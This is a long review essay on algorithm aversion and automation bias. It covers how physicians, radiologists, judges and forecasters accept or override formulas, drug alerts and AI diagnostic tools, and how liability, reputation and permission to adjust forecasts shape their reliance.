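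Afterwards the researchers interviewed the six physicians who had used the formula most. All six said that it gave them no new information and that they wanted to stop using it. Only one considered the time it took a problem. Several had noticed that a patient whose electrocardiogram showed an obvious heart attack could get the same score as one with an old and unrelated abnormality. Physicians who had seen this happen trusted the formula less for later patients too.

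Dietvorst's participants reacted to errors in much the same way, but these physicians had a better reason. They could read the electrocardiogram themselves, so they were right to disregard the score when it missed an obvious heart attack. The score may still have been useful when the electrocardiogram was unclear, and borderline patients were the ones it had helped before.

The benefit was also hard for physicians to see. Corey and Merenstein calculated that a 30% cut in unnecessary admissions would change the decision for only one chest-pain patient in 16. Among 71 patients, that is four or five decisions spread over the whole staff, and nobody would have known at the time which ones they were.

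It is unclear whether the physicians were mistaken to use the formula so little (2.8% usage). In the unit for lower-risk patients, false alarms fell from 71% to zero with the formula, but this group had only 16 patients. Across all monitored beds, false alarms fell from 39% to 25%, which could have been chance. A later version of the formula separated sick from healthy patients about as well as physicians did. The argument for the formula was that consulting it would help physicians make fewer unnecessary admissions, but the Pittsburgh trial was too small to settle whether it did.

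A decision aid also had little effect on physicians at a university hospital, where researchers attached a rule for predicting heart attacks to the back of the emergency department's patient forms. The 68 physicians reported looking at the rule for 115 of 252 patients, and it changed one decision. More senior physicians were less likely to look at it.

However, counting how often physicians use a rule can miss some of its influence. *What alters physicians' decisions to admit to the coronary care unit?* (1997) describes a trial at a 100-bed rural hospital, where residents were to receive cards with the formula's probabilities in alternate weeks. Their admission decisions improved after the researchers explained the formula, before anyone had used a card, so there was no further improvement for the trial to detect.

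### Drug alerts

Physicians most often overrule much simpler software. When a physician orders a drug, the hospital's system checks the order against the patient's allergies, other medicines and kidney function, and shows an alert if it finds a conflict. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which physicians overrode between 46% and 96% of these alerts.

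*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports 4.4 million alerts from 5.1 million drug orders at two Saudi hospitals, where inpatient orders averaged more than three alerts each. Physicians overrode 95% of the alerts and gave no reason for over a third of the overrides.

Physicians are right to override many of these alerts. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, reviewers read the records behind 382 alerts and considered only 28, or 7.3%, clinically relevant. They had picked 20 drugs whose alerts physicians often overrode, so the share of relevant alerts is probably higher in general. A physician who dismissed all 382 alerts unread would have been right 93% of the time but would have missed the 28 relevant ones.

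In most of the studies in Poly and colleagues' review, pharmacists or physicians used guidelines and the patient's chart to judge whether overrides were appropriate. The table shows the results of one such study, which covered outpatient practices between 2009 and 2011.

| Type of alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 77% | 92% |
| Duplicate drug | 29% | 82% |
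| Patient's age | 79% | 39% |
| Interaction between drugs | 60% | 12% |
| Kidney function | 78% | 12% |

Physicians overrode allergy and kidney alerts equally often, but they were nearly always right to override the allergy alerts and nearly always wrong to override the kidney alerts. Multiplying the override rate by the share of overrides that were wrong shows that physicians wrongly dismissed about 6% of all allergy alerts and 69% of all kidney alerts.

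Reviewers' verdicts also depend on which overrides they see. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, which concerns drugs that can harm the kidneys, drew 200 of its 300 overrides from the prescribers who overrode most often. In their review, Poly and colleagues list 29% of these overrides as appropriate, which may be too low for the average prescriber. Still, all five studies in the review that examined harm from drugs found more of it after inappropriate overrides.

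A common reason physicians override an alert is that the patient has taken the drug before without trouble. For an allergy alert, this can be a broken-leg fact. But physicians also seem to rely heavily on it where it may be weaker evidence. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers alerts about common painkillers for patients whose genes make them slow to break the drugs down. Physicians overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts. The published counts imply that they overrode 60% when the patient had a history of taking such drugs and only 4% otherwise. Harm could build up slowly and go unnoticed for some time, so earlier use without symptoms is not always reassuring.

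These physicians were reading the alerts, since they also overrode fewer of them for patients with the riskier gene variants. When most alerts are false, physicians may stop reading them. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how overriding can become automatic, until a physician clicks past the rare alert that would have prevented an injury. That physician is rejecting good advice out of a habit he formed in response to earlier bad advice.

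### Radiologists with an AI's predictions

Unlike alerts, an algorithm that reads chest X-rays competes with physicians at diagnosis. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested such an algorithm on 227 professional radiologists. The algorithm dates from 2019, so the experiment is better evidence of how radiologists use predictions than of what AI can now do.

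The radiologists assessed patients from a set of 324 past cases. They saw the X-ray alone, with the AI's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. Beforehand, they read about the AI's accuracy and studied 50 examples of its output. For each possible abnormality, they gave a probability and decided whether the patient needed treatment or further tests. Few X-ray diagnoses have a definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues scored the answers against the pooled opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

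The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Given one patient with an abnormality and one without, it assigned a higher probability of abnormality to the patient who had one 85% of the time. An ideal combination of the AI's prediction and a radiologist's would have raised this to 88%. In practice, radiologists who saw the AI's predictions did no better on average than those who did not. Clinical history, which the AI lacked, reduced the radiologists' errors by 4%.

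After seeing the AI's predictions, the radiologists moved their own about 18% of the way toward them, a weight of advice of roughly 0.18. Only 16% considered the AI inaccurate when asked afterwards. A low weight was reasonable for the roughly one-fifth of radiologists who were more accurate than the AI, but for most it was too low.

But underweighting the AI's predictions cannot explain the result by itself, because Agarwal and colleagues show mathematically that people who only underweight a prediction still gain something from it. The radiologists also mistakenly treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own judgment, although both were based on the same image.

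Suppose a patient has a 20% chance of pneumonia, and a shadow on the X-ray raises it to 50%. The AI's estimate, based on the same shadow, is also 50%. It adds no new information, so the radiologist should stay at 50%. If he counts the shadow again as fresh evidence, he goes to 80%. If he also gives the AI only half its proper weight, he still goes to 67%, so seeing the AI's estimate has made his own worse even though he trusted the AI too little.

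In the experiment, the AI helped when it was confident that an abnormality was absent and did harm when it was uncertain. It helped radiologists who had been unsure and made confident ones less accurate. These gains and losses cancelled out. An average effect of zero can therefore hide both under-use and over-use in the same group of experts, and sometimes in the same reading.

### Physicians with language models

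*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known trial with a chatbot. In late 2023, 50 American physicians spent an hour on up to six written cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, along with their usual references, and half had only the references. Graders who did not know which group an answer came from awarded points for plausible diagnoses, findings for and against each one, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

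The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone, with a prompt that the researchers had refined, scored 92%. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, notes that the trial did not test why the physicians gained so little, although many people have taken the result as proof that doctors reject a better machine. The physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions, but they may also have asked poor questions and never received the answers that GPT-4 gave the researchers. Of the 50 participants, 14 had used such a model once or never.

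At least 22 of the 25 physicians who had access to the chatbot used it, and no transcripts survive for the other three. The scoring may also have favoured the chatbot, because much of the credit was for listing evidence, and a physician with an hour for six cases has reason to be brief.

Two trials published in 2025 make the first result look less typical. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* gave 92 physicians five cases requiring decisions about treatment and care, again with or without GPT-4. In McDuff and colleagues' trial, 20 physicians listed up to ten possible diagnoses for difficult published cases, some with help from a Google model. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) collects the scores. The last column below shows the physicians' gain from AI divided by the AI's lead over unaided physicians.

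| Trial | Physicians alone | Physicians with AI | AI alone | Share of the lead captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, 2024 | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| Management, 2025 | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% | 91% |
| Difficult diagnoses, 2025 | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% | 50% |

These shares are rough. In the 2024 trial, the margin of error on the physicians' gain ran from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 8, so their share could be anywhere from nothing to nearly half. The management result is firmer. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports an adjusted gain of 6.5 points, with a margin from 2.7 to 10.2. It also reports that physicians with GPT-4 spent about two minutes longer on each case, which suggests they were considering its output.

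The last row allows a minimum estimate of how often physicians rejected correct advice, which none of these scores measures directly. The AI's list included the right diagnosis in 59.1% of cases, and the assisted physicians' list did in 51.7%. If the physicians saw answers as good as those the AI produced on its own, they must have left out a correct diagnosis in at least 7.4% of cases, or one in eight of those the AI got right. The true number is higher if they also found diagnoses the AI had missed, and lower if the AI gave worse answers to their questions than it did on its own.

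The physicians' lists had room for ten diagnoses, so they could add the AI's suggestion while giving up almost nothing. Treatment decisions leave less room for compromise, yet physicians made better use of the AI for those. The type of task evidently matters, but with only one trial of each type, nobody can be sure which feature caused the difference.

### The gap in 2026

AI has since increased its lead over physicians working alone. In a study by researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, OpenAI's o1 model scored 89% on management cases, compared with 34% for physicians. For 76 real emergency patients, the model gave the exact diagnosis or a close one at triage 67% of the time, compared with 55% for the physicians. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes a case in which an AI correctly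 suggested, based on a patient's records, that lupus, an immune disorder, was causing inflammation of the heart.

The models in these studies were still given their information, whereas the AI in Microsoft's study, published in *Science* in October 2026, had to ask for it. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) explains that the system, MAI-DxO, simulates a panel of clinical experts. It decides what to ask the patient, orders tests based on the answers and revises its diagnosis as results arrive.

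EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that Microsoft's MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians found it 36% of the time with textbooks and online references, and 22% of the time without them. On more typical emergency department cases, the AI scored 80% and physicians 47%.

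If the 83% and 36% applied to the same complex cases, it would be hard for a physician to overrule the system successfully. The AI was wrong in 17% of cases, so the physicians could have been right against it in 17% at most. Even then, the AI would have been right against them in 64%. When only one of the two was right, it would have been the AI nearly four times out of five, and more often if both were right on more of the same cases.

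The physicians never saw MAI-DxO's diagnoses, so the study does not measure algorithm aversion. Its results do indicate that rejecting the AI would usually be a mistake in cases like these. However, the comparison left out specialists, who would often handle such patients, and the patients were simulated. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess in which real patients will talk to the system.

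### Following wrong advice

Physicians also accept advice they should reject. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions in the main set wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. All of them could see the mammograms and so could have caught the errors, which makes this a fairly clear case of automation bias.

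That experiment compares good advice with bad advice, but measuring the harm from bad advice also requires knowing how physicians perform unaided. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues measured this in the same year with 457 hospital clinicians, who read descriptions of patients with acute breathing failure and judged the cause. Unaided, they were right 73% of the time. Predictions from an ordinary AI model raised their accuracy by about 3 percentage points, while predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11. Showing clinicians which parts of the X-ray the model had relied on did not reliably protect them from the biased predictions.

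Chatbots can mislead physicians in the same way. In 2025, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran a trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. All of them received advice from ChatGPT on six cases, but for half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those physicians scored 73%, while the others scored 85%. The training did not fully protect them from the errors, but the trial had no untrained group, so we can't tell whether the training helped.

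In all three experiments, the researchers set the error rate of the advice far higher than a hospital would tolerate in a product. The experiments show that physicians follow bad advice when they receive it, but they can't show that physicians should follow advice less in general.

### Skill loss in colonoscopy

An expert who relies on a good algorithm for long enough may become worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from four Polish centres that introduced an AI for spotting polyps during colonoscopy at the end of 2021. In a 2025 paper, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without the AI in the three months before it arrived with those done without it in the three months after, when the same doctors were using it for some patients.

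Before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 ordinary colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 ordinary colonoscopies. This is a drop of 6 percentage points, with a confidence interval of about 2 to 10 points. All 19 doctors were experienced, so the drop can't be explained by a failure to learn the skill in the first place.

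The study was observational, so a change in something other than the AI between the two periods, such as the workload or the mix of patients, may explain the drop. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of procedures. The doctors may instead have paid less attention because they were used to the program pointing things out, and if so, they might recover quickly without it. The drop also does not mean that patients were worse off when the AI was running.

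A doctor who has stopped searching the screen carefully is less likely to notice what the AI has missed, so his overrides become less useful. After de Dombal's trial in Leeds, the doctors lost what they had gained from the program and their performance fell back towards its old level, whereas the Polish doctors seem to have become worse than when they started.

### Conditions for under-use and over-use

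Physicians ignored advice most when they had to go and get it or could dismiss it with a click. To use the cardiac formula, they had to take a worksheet from a dispenser, and no one noticed if they didn't. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports that at one specialty hospital, mandatory alerts stopped 97% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings 54% and reminders 1%. The hospital used stronger alerts for some kinds of problem than for others, so part of the difference may reflect how serious the problems were rather than the form of the alert.

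Physicians relied too much on the suggestion when it appeared beside the case and they had to give an answer either way. Accepting it then took no extra effort, but rejecting it meant finding a reason. The mammography and chest X-ray experiments both used this setup.

Timing probably matters too, because a physician who has already settled on a diagnosis may read later advice as a challenge to it. *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs* describes a randomised trial in which early suggestions made doctors more accurate. Each of the nine simulated patients had a disease that a doctor could easily mistake for another, such as a lung clot that looked like a chest infection. Early advice would presumably also do more harm when it was wrong, since the doctor would not yet have an opinion to weigh against it.

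More experienced physicians relied more on their own judgement, which led them to miss good advice but also protected them from bad advice. Senior emergency physicians were the least likely to look at the heart-attack rule, and senior radiologists were the best at resisting false suggestions about mammograms. Whether a hospital should want more of this self-reliance depends on how often its software is right about its own patients, compared with its own doctors.

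Some differences between physicians come from the cases they handle. Emergency physicians overrode 4% of the genetic painkiller alerts, and rheumatologists overrode 57%. Rheumatologists treat chronic joint disease, and many of their patients have presumably taken these drugs for years, so the rheumatologists had more occasions to think they knew better than the alert. Fear of liability, or of looking less competent to patients, may also affect how physicians respond, but none of these records show whether a response came from such motives or from honest disagreement about the patient.

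## Reasons professionals give for refusing, and the part played by blame

Hospital records show how often physicians dismissed advice, but rarely why. Professionals have been explaining their objections to advocates of formulas since the 1950s, and Grove and Meehl collected 17 of these objections. They considered most of them confused or uninformed, but thought a few raised real problems. An objection justifies refusing a formula only if it shows that the formula is less accurate than the studies suggest or that something besides accuracy should determine whether to use it.

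### Unique cases and group statistics

Many clinicians share Gordon Allport's objection that group statistics do not apply to a unique person. Grove and Meehl ask the reader to imagine a patient who asks a physician how often an operation works and how many people die of it. Few patients would be satisfied if the physician replied that percentages make no difference because the patient is unique.

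Dawes, Faust and Meehl used Russian roulette to answer the objection that group statistics don't apply to a single case. In Grove and Meehl's version, a dictator forces a prisoner to play once but lets him choose between two revolvers. The first has one live round and five empty chambers, and the second has five live rounds and one empty chamber. Even though there is no long run over which to average, the prisoner would choose the first revolver, because it gives him a five in six chance of living instead of one in six.

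The example shows that a probability can guide a single decision, but not which probability to use. The revolver's odds follow from its known number of chambers, while a patient belongs to many groups at once. Grove and Meehl accept this difficulty and illustrate it with the chance that Meehl, then 75, would die within a year. His damaged heart valve raised the figure for white men of his age, his daily five-mile walk lowered it, and his thickened heart muscle raised it again, though each figure was correct for the group it described.

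The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest group that still has enough cases to give a stable rate. But ten yes-or-no facts divide people into 1,024 groups, and a file of 4,000 past cases would leave about four in each. Statisticians therefore have to choose which facts to use, and two competent ones could give the same patient different odds. A clinician who says that the formula has put his patient in the wrong group may be right, though he needs some evidence that the better group has a different rate.

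The objection also has some force in broken-leg cases. Grove and Meehl concede that these might together make up a sizeable share of patients, even though each kind is rare. They would still set a high threshold for overruling the formula, and the studies of overruling suggest that most experts do it too readily.

Some clinicians accept the studies but say that the results don't apply to them personally. Grove and Meehl call this narcissism. They ask what entitles a clinician to assume that he is one of those who beat the formula, if only one or two in a hundred do. About a tenth of the bail judges did beat their algorithm, so a professional who claims to be an exception may be right, but only a record of his own predictions could support the claim.

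### Qualitative facts, human dignity and a changing world

Professionals also object that the important facts about a person are in nurses' notes and life histories, which contain no numbers. Grove and Meehl reply that people can code anything they can write down. For example, a clerk could go through a delinquent's file and count every word that means "aggressive". They admit that coding loses some of the flavour of a good case history, but doubt that what is lost helps with prediction. Language models that read parole transcripts have since weakened the objection further. It still applies to things that nobody records, such as a patient's manner when he answers a question.

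Clinicians have also complained that formulas are cold and treat people as objects. Grove and Meehl answer that a physician who chooses penicillin because it works best on average can still be kind to the patient. They also accuse the objectors of immorality. They argue that caring for someone means wanting what is good for that person, so a clinician who uses a less accurate method because it feels warmer is putting his own feelings first.

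This reply is convincing when the prediction serves the person it describes, as a prognosis does. It is weaker for a parole forecast, which mainly serves the public, and a prisoner might reasonably want a hearing from someone who can be moved by what he says. It is weaker still in war. Lushenko (2025), in *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield*, recalls a warning by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots that remote weapons reduce their targets to "data points". Better identification could spare bystanders, but someone who thinks that no machine should select people to kill can still reject an algorithm he knows to be accurate.

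One objection is that a formula goes out of date as the world changes. Grove and Meehl reply that a clinician's experience does too. They would recheck a formula every few years and insist on new studies after something like a major change in the probation laws. But they overlook the period just after such a change. A parole officer can allow for the new law the day he reads it, while the formula can't be updated until there are new outcomes to study.

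### Explanations from the advocates of formulas

After replying to the objections, Grove and Meehl asked why professionals kept making them. Meehl had proposed seven factors in 1986, and the 1996 article lists six. Some concern self-interest. If a court employs 20 social workers to write reports, and two of them could do as well with a formula, the other 18 have reason to worry about their jobs. Others concern self-image. Grove and Meehl compare the professionals to senior partners in a law firm, who would be unhappy to learn that experienced paralegals can predict an appeal court's rulings as well as they can, even if the partners' jobs were safe.

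Grove and Meehl also suggested that professionals are attached to their theories, think formulas dehumanising and dislike seeing computers beat people at mental work. But they thought poor education was probably the biggest factor. They wrote that many clinicians had never heard that anyone had compared formulas with clinical judgment.

These were conjectures by two advocates of formulas, who offered no data on why any particular clinician had refused one. Such explanations also can't show that a refusal was mistaken. A social worker who fears losing his job may still be right that the formula does badly in his district.

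The *Survey on the Use of Clinical and Mechanical Prediction Methods* (2009), from Grove and Meehl's university, provides a partial test. It went to 491 clinical psychologists, of whom 183 replied. Nearly all of them (98%) combined facts informally, and 31% used mechanical methods, so most of those who used mechanical methods must have done both. The most common reason respondents gave for avoiding mechanical methods was that they thought the methods were conceptually misguided. This is an objection on principle, though a questionnaire is a poor way to find out whether people also fear for their income or status.

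The survey gives the education conjecture some support. How much the psychologists' graduate schools had discussed mechanical prediction largely accounted for most of the other relationships in the data. However, people who already like statistics may choose schools that discuss it more, or remember those classes better. When the researchers tried to predict who used mechanical methods, no predictor passed a check for chance findings.

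### Worries about liability

The fear of being held responsible, which is missing from Grove and Meehl's list, comes up in recent interviews and surveys about medical AI. In the psychiatry study *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, one physician said that if a psychiatrist trusted the machine and the patient died by suicide, it would still be the psychiatrist's fault. Others worried about the legal risk of acting against a tool's recommendation.

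It is hard to say how common the worry is. *Provider Attitudes and Perceptions on Using Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* pooled four surveys with 275 respondents and estimated that 38% were concerned about accountability for a wrong diagnosis, but the individual surveys ranged from 12% to 85%, so the average means little. In the survey with 85%, only 28% of respondents were familiar with AI. In another survey, 77% were familiar with AI and 19% were concerned, although the country and the share of senior staff were similar. Familiarity may have reassured respondents, or less anxious doctors may have been quicker to try AI.

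A British evaluation, *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, reports interviews from before and after a hospital introduced a program for prioritising chest X-rays. Beforehand, liability was the radiologists' main legal and ethical worry. Some were wary at first of disagreeing with the program, but they soon became comfortable overriding it because they had the patient's history and earlier images, which the program lacked. This does not show that their overrides were correct, but at this hospital fear of blame initially made some radiologists reluctant to override the software, and experience reduced that fear.

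### Patients' opinions of doctors who use decision aids

Some evidence supports professionals who think that using a decision aid will make them look less able. *Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Assisted Diagnostic Aid* (Arkes, Shaffer and Medow, 2007) reports four experiments with written accounts of a consultation. Students imagined that they might have a broken ankle or a blood clot in the leg. Depending on the version, the doctor used no aid, an unspecified computer aid or one developed at a prestigious medical centre. The students rated the doctor's diagnostic ability highest when he used no aid, and so did 74 patients in a clinic's waiting room.

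The fourth experiment used 131 third- and fourth-year medical students, whose training might have led them to judge differently. They judged a doctor who used no aid, followed one, or defied one by treating more or less aggressively than it recommended. They too thought most highly of the doctor who used no aid. A physician who used one could therefore expect to lose some standing with future colleagues as well as with patients, whether or not he followed its advice.

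People seem to mark physicians down for consulting a computer rather than for needing help. Karnopp, Morrison and Shaffer (2008), in *Diagnostic aids and overall physician ratings*, note that physicians who asked a human expert received higher ratings for diagnostic ability. Shaffer, Probst and colleagues (2013) investigated the difference in three further studies, reported in *Why Do Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Based Diagnostic Support System?* According to ECRI's summary, *Why Are Patients More Concerned When Physicians Use Decision Support Tools?* (2013), patients preferred doctors who decided alone or consulted colleagues, but were less likely to blame a doctor for a bad outcome if the doctor had used an electronic aid.

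In *Effect of Having, but Not Consulting, a Computerized Diagnostic Aid*, Pezzo, Nash and colleagues report an experiment in which some participants read about a physician who had an aid available but never consulted it. Not consulting the aid made no significant difference to how competent participants thought the physician was, whether the case ended well or badly.

On this evidence, a doctor who cares about his reputation has a reason to avoid the aid, and will regret avoiding it only if something goes wrong. But most of these experiments are more than a decade old, and patients who use chatbots themselves may no longer think less of a doctor who uses an aid.

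### Mock jurors and medical AI

Legal scholars expected malpractice law to make doctors refuse unusual advice from AI, since courts have traditionally protected doctors who give standard care. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this on a representative sample of American adults in March 2020. Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used an AI to recommend doses of a chemotherapy drug. The AI recommended either the standard dose or one five times as large. The doctor accepted the advice or gave the other dose, and the patient always came to harm. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision.

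In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with American and German laypeople and with German physicians. They included the physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The table gives the average ratings, and higher numbers mean less blame.

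| Dose the doctor gave | Did the AI recommend it? | US adults, 2020 | US adults, repeat | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Yes | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | No | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard | Yes | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard | No | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

In the 2020 results, following the AI's advice raised a doctor's rating by 1.22 points whichever dose he gave, while giving the standard dose raised it by 0.68, so agreement with the AI mattered more than medical custom. A doctor who gave the standard dose against the AI's advice was rated slightly lower than one who gave five times as much on its recommendation. Refusing unusual advice did not protect the doctor, although the legal scholars had expected it to.

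Tacconelli and colleagues describe their American results as a replication, and the pattern is the same. But the AI's backing raised ratings by only 0.42 points, about a third as much as before. The two studies recruited people through different companies, so the drop may not reflect a change in public opinion. In all three of the newer samples, doctors who accepted the nonstandard advice and doctors who rejected it received statistically equivalent ratings. The average rating was above the midpoint of 4 in every condition but one, so a jury would have had a fair amount of sympathy for most of these doctors.

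Participants knew that the AI had regulatory approval, but not how often it was right. They also knew that the patient had been harmed, which makes rejected advice look correct in hindsight. A doctor who had good grounds for overruling the AI but was unlucky would get the same low rating as a careless one. Real jurors would hear expert witnesses for both sides, which might reduce the effect.

Radiologists face a similar penalty. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people judged radiologists who had missed an abnormality. In the case of a missed brain bleed, just over 56% sided with the patient when the account did not mention AI, half did when an AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters did when the AI had found it.

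When participants learned how often the AI's all-clears were wrong, the share who sided against a radiologist whose AI had also missed the bleed fell from a half to a third. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, suspects that without this information people think of AI as magic.

The way a hospital organises the work also affects blame. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a later experiment by some of the same researchers, with 282 mock jurors and an AI that always flagged the bleed. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in his duty of care if he looked at the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% if he had also read it beforehand. He was equally wrong in both cases, but the extra reading presumably made him look more careful.

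### When blame favours refusal and when it favours compliance

These experiments gave different results because they concern different moments. Patients rated a doctor lower for consulting a computer when he could have managed without one. The mock jurors judged a doctor whose hospital already had the AI, after it had given its advice and the patient had been injured. The risk of blame should therefore encourage professionals to refuse a tool while it is optional and unfamiliar, and to follow its advice once it is routine.

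The law could strengthen that shift. According to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*, most legal experts hold the physician responsible for the final decision when AI only advises. But if using a tool becomes part of standard care, ignoring it could count as negligence. Some hospitals already store the AI's findings permanently with the images, according to *Radiologist burnout*, so a patient's lawyer could easily discover that the radiologist had disagreed with them.

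The pressure to comply also depends on the advice. A missed bleed can lead to a lawsuit, but an unnecessary scan seldom does, so a nervous radiologist has more reason to accept an alarm than an all-clear. Grayson Baird, a co-author of both radiology experiments, thinks that the consequences of disagreeing with AI have become too severe, and that patients suffer needless tests and anxiety as a result. The judges who followed more recommendations to detain just before an election may have made a similar calculation, since voters hear about defendants who offend while on release but not about detained defendants who would not have offended.

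Fear of blame can make a professional reject a better algorithm or obey a worse one. If he already knows whether the algorithm is more accurate than he is, showing him its record will not change his behaviour. Showing the record to the people who will judge him might do more good.

The public's reaction seems to give soldiers a reason to leave more to the machine. Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, ran three survey experiments on a representative sample of Americans, varying how much a weapon system did by itself. The more autonomous the system was, the less people blamed the drone operator when a mistake killed civilians. They also trusted more autonomous systems less in the way one trusts a person, although their trust in the systems' reliability hardly changed.

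The result comes from varying a machine's autonomy, not whether an operator overrules its advice, so it doesn't show how people would judge an override that went wrong. An operator worried about public opinion might therefore be wrong to conclude from it that he is safer if the machine decides. An officer also answers to superiors and courts, and the law may hold him responsible however much the machine did. *AI for Military Support* (Schneier on Security, 2026) describes experiments in which Israeli military personnel rejected an algorithm's targeting advice most strongly when many bystanders were at risk. They may have feared the blame, or they may have been unwilling to risk so many lives on a program's recommendation.

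## Experiments and histories in which refusal declined

Consumer lenders, weather forecasters and professional Go players once refused formulas but now use them every day, though they changed at very different speeds. Experimenters have also found ways to make people more willing to use a model within a single session.

A remedy for refusal can help people tell good advice from bad, or it can make them follow more of both. Suppose a person and a program answer yes-or-no questions and disagree on 100 of them. If the program is right in 70 of those cases, then accepting its answer ten more times corrects seven mistakes and adds three. If it is right in only 40, the same change corrects four and adds six. An experiment that uses only a good algorithm therefore can't show that its remedy would be safe with a bad one.

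### Letting people adjust the forecast

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested whether people would accept an imperfect model if they could slightly change its answers. In the first experiment, 288 people in a university laboratory predicted how 20 high-school students had ranked on a mathematics test. The participants had nine facts about each student and could choose to use a model that had the same facts. Everyone learned that the model missed by 17.5 percentiles on average.

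When participants had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all, 32% chose the model. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it. In a third group, which could overrule the model completely but for only 10 of the 20 students, 73% chose it.

A second experiment, with 816 online workers, tightened the limit.

| Largest change allowed | Chose the model | Average change by those who chose it |
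|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | None |
| 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.0 |
| 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.6 |
| 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.3 |

People wanted some control over the forecasts but hardly cared how much. They didn't use all the control they had, but those who could move a forecast by up to 10 percentiles still moved it by 5 on average, so a limit of 2 should have felt restrictive.

Limiting adjustments also limits how much error people can add. If nobody can move a forecast by more than 2 percentiles, nobody's average error can exceed the model's by more than 2. The third experiment tested looser control by having people choose a method for ten more forecasts after a practice round. Those who relied on themselves missed by 24.5 percentiles on average, those who adjusted the model freely by 20.3, those who adjusted it by up to 10 percentiles by 17.9, and those who left it alone by 18.2. The last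 two figures are statistically indistinguishable. Although people chose their own method, the researchers had randomly assigned them to be offered either free or limited adjustment, and those offered limited adjustment did better.

Free adjustment is therefore worth allowing only if many people would otherwise refuse the model. Taking those errors at face value, if a share *u* of people accept a fixed model and the rest use their own judgement, the average error is

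24.5 − 6.3*u*

With 32% acceptance this comes to 22.5, so letting everyone adjust freely, at 20.3, would be a clear improvement. The two policies are equally accurate when about two-thirds of people accept the fixed model, and above that free adjustment makes the forecasts worse. An organisation that can require its staff to use the model's answer would therefore lose accuracy by letting them change it, though the staff might be happier. In the practice round, people who could not change the forecasts were less satisfied than people who could.

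A tight limit on adjustments works badly in a broken-leg case. Someone who can move a forecast by only 2 points can lower the estimated chance that Professor Glotz will go to the cinema from 90% to only 88%. Dietvorst and colleagues accept that large changes may help when forecasters have important information that the model lacks. Allowing a fixed number of complete overrides would suit such cases better. It would also suit yes-or-no decisions, which can't be adjusted slightly.

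Letting people adjust forecasts seems to make them more willing to commit to any imperfect source, not only an algorithm. In a supplementary study, some participants could use a model's forecasts and others could use an earlier participant's, with the same stated error for both. Permission to adjust raised the share who chose the model from 46% to 69% and the share who chose the person from 21% to 41%. These experiments give no evidence that permission to adjust also makes people more careful about committing to a bad source.

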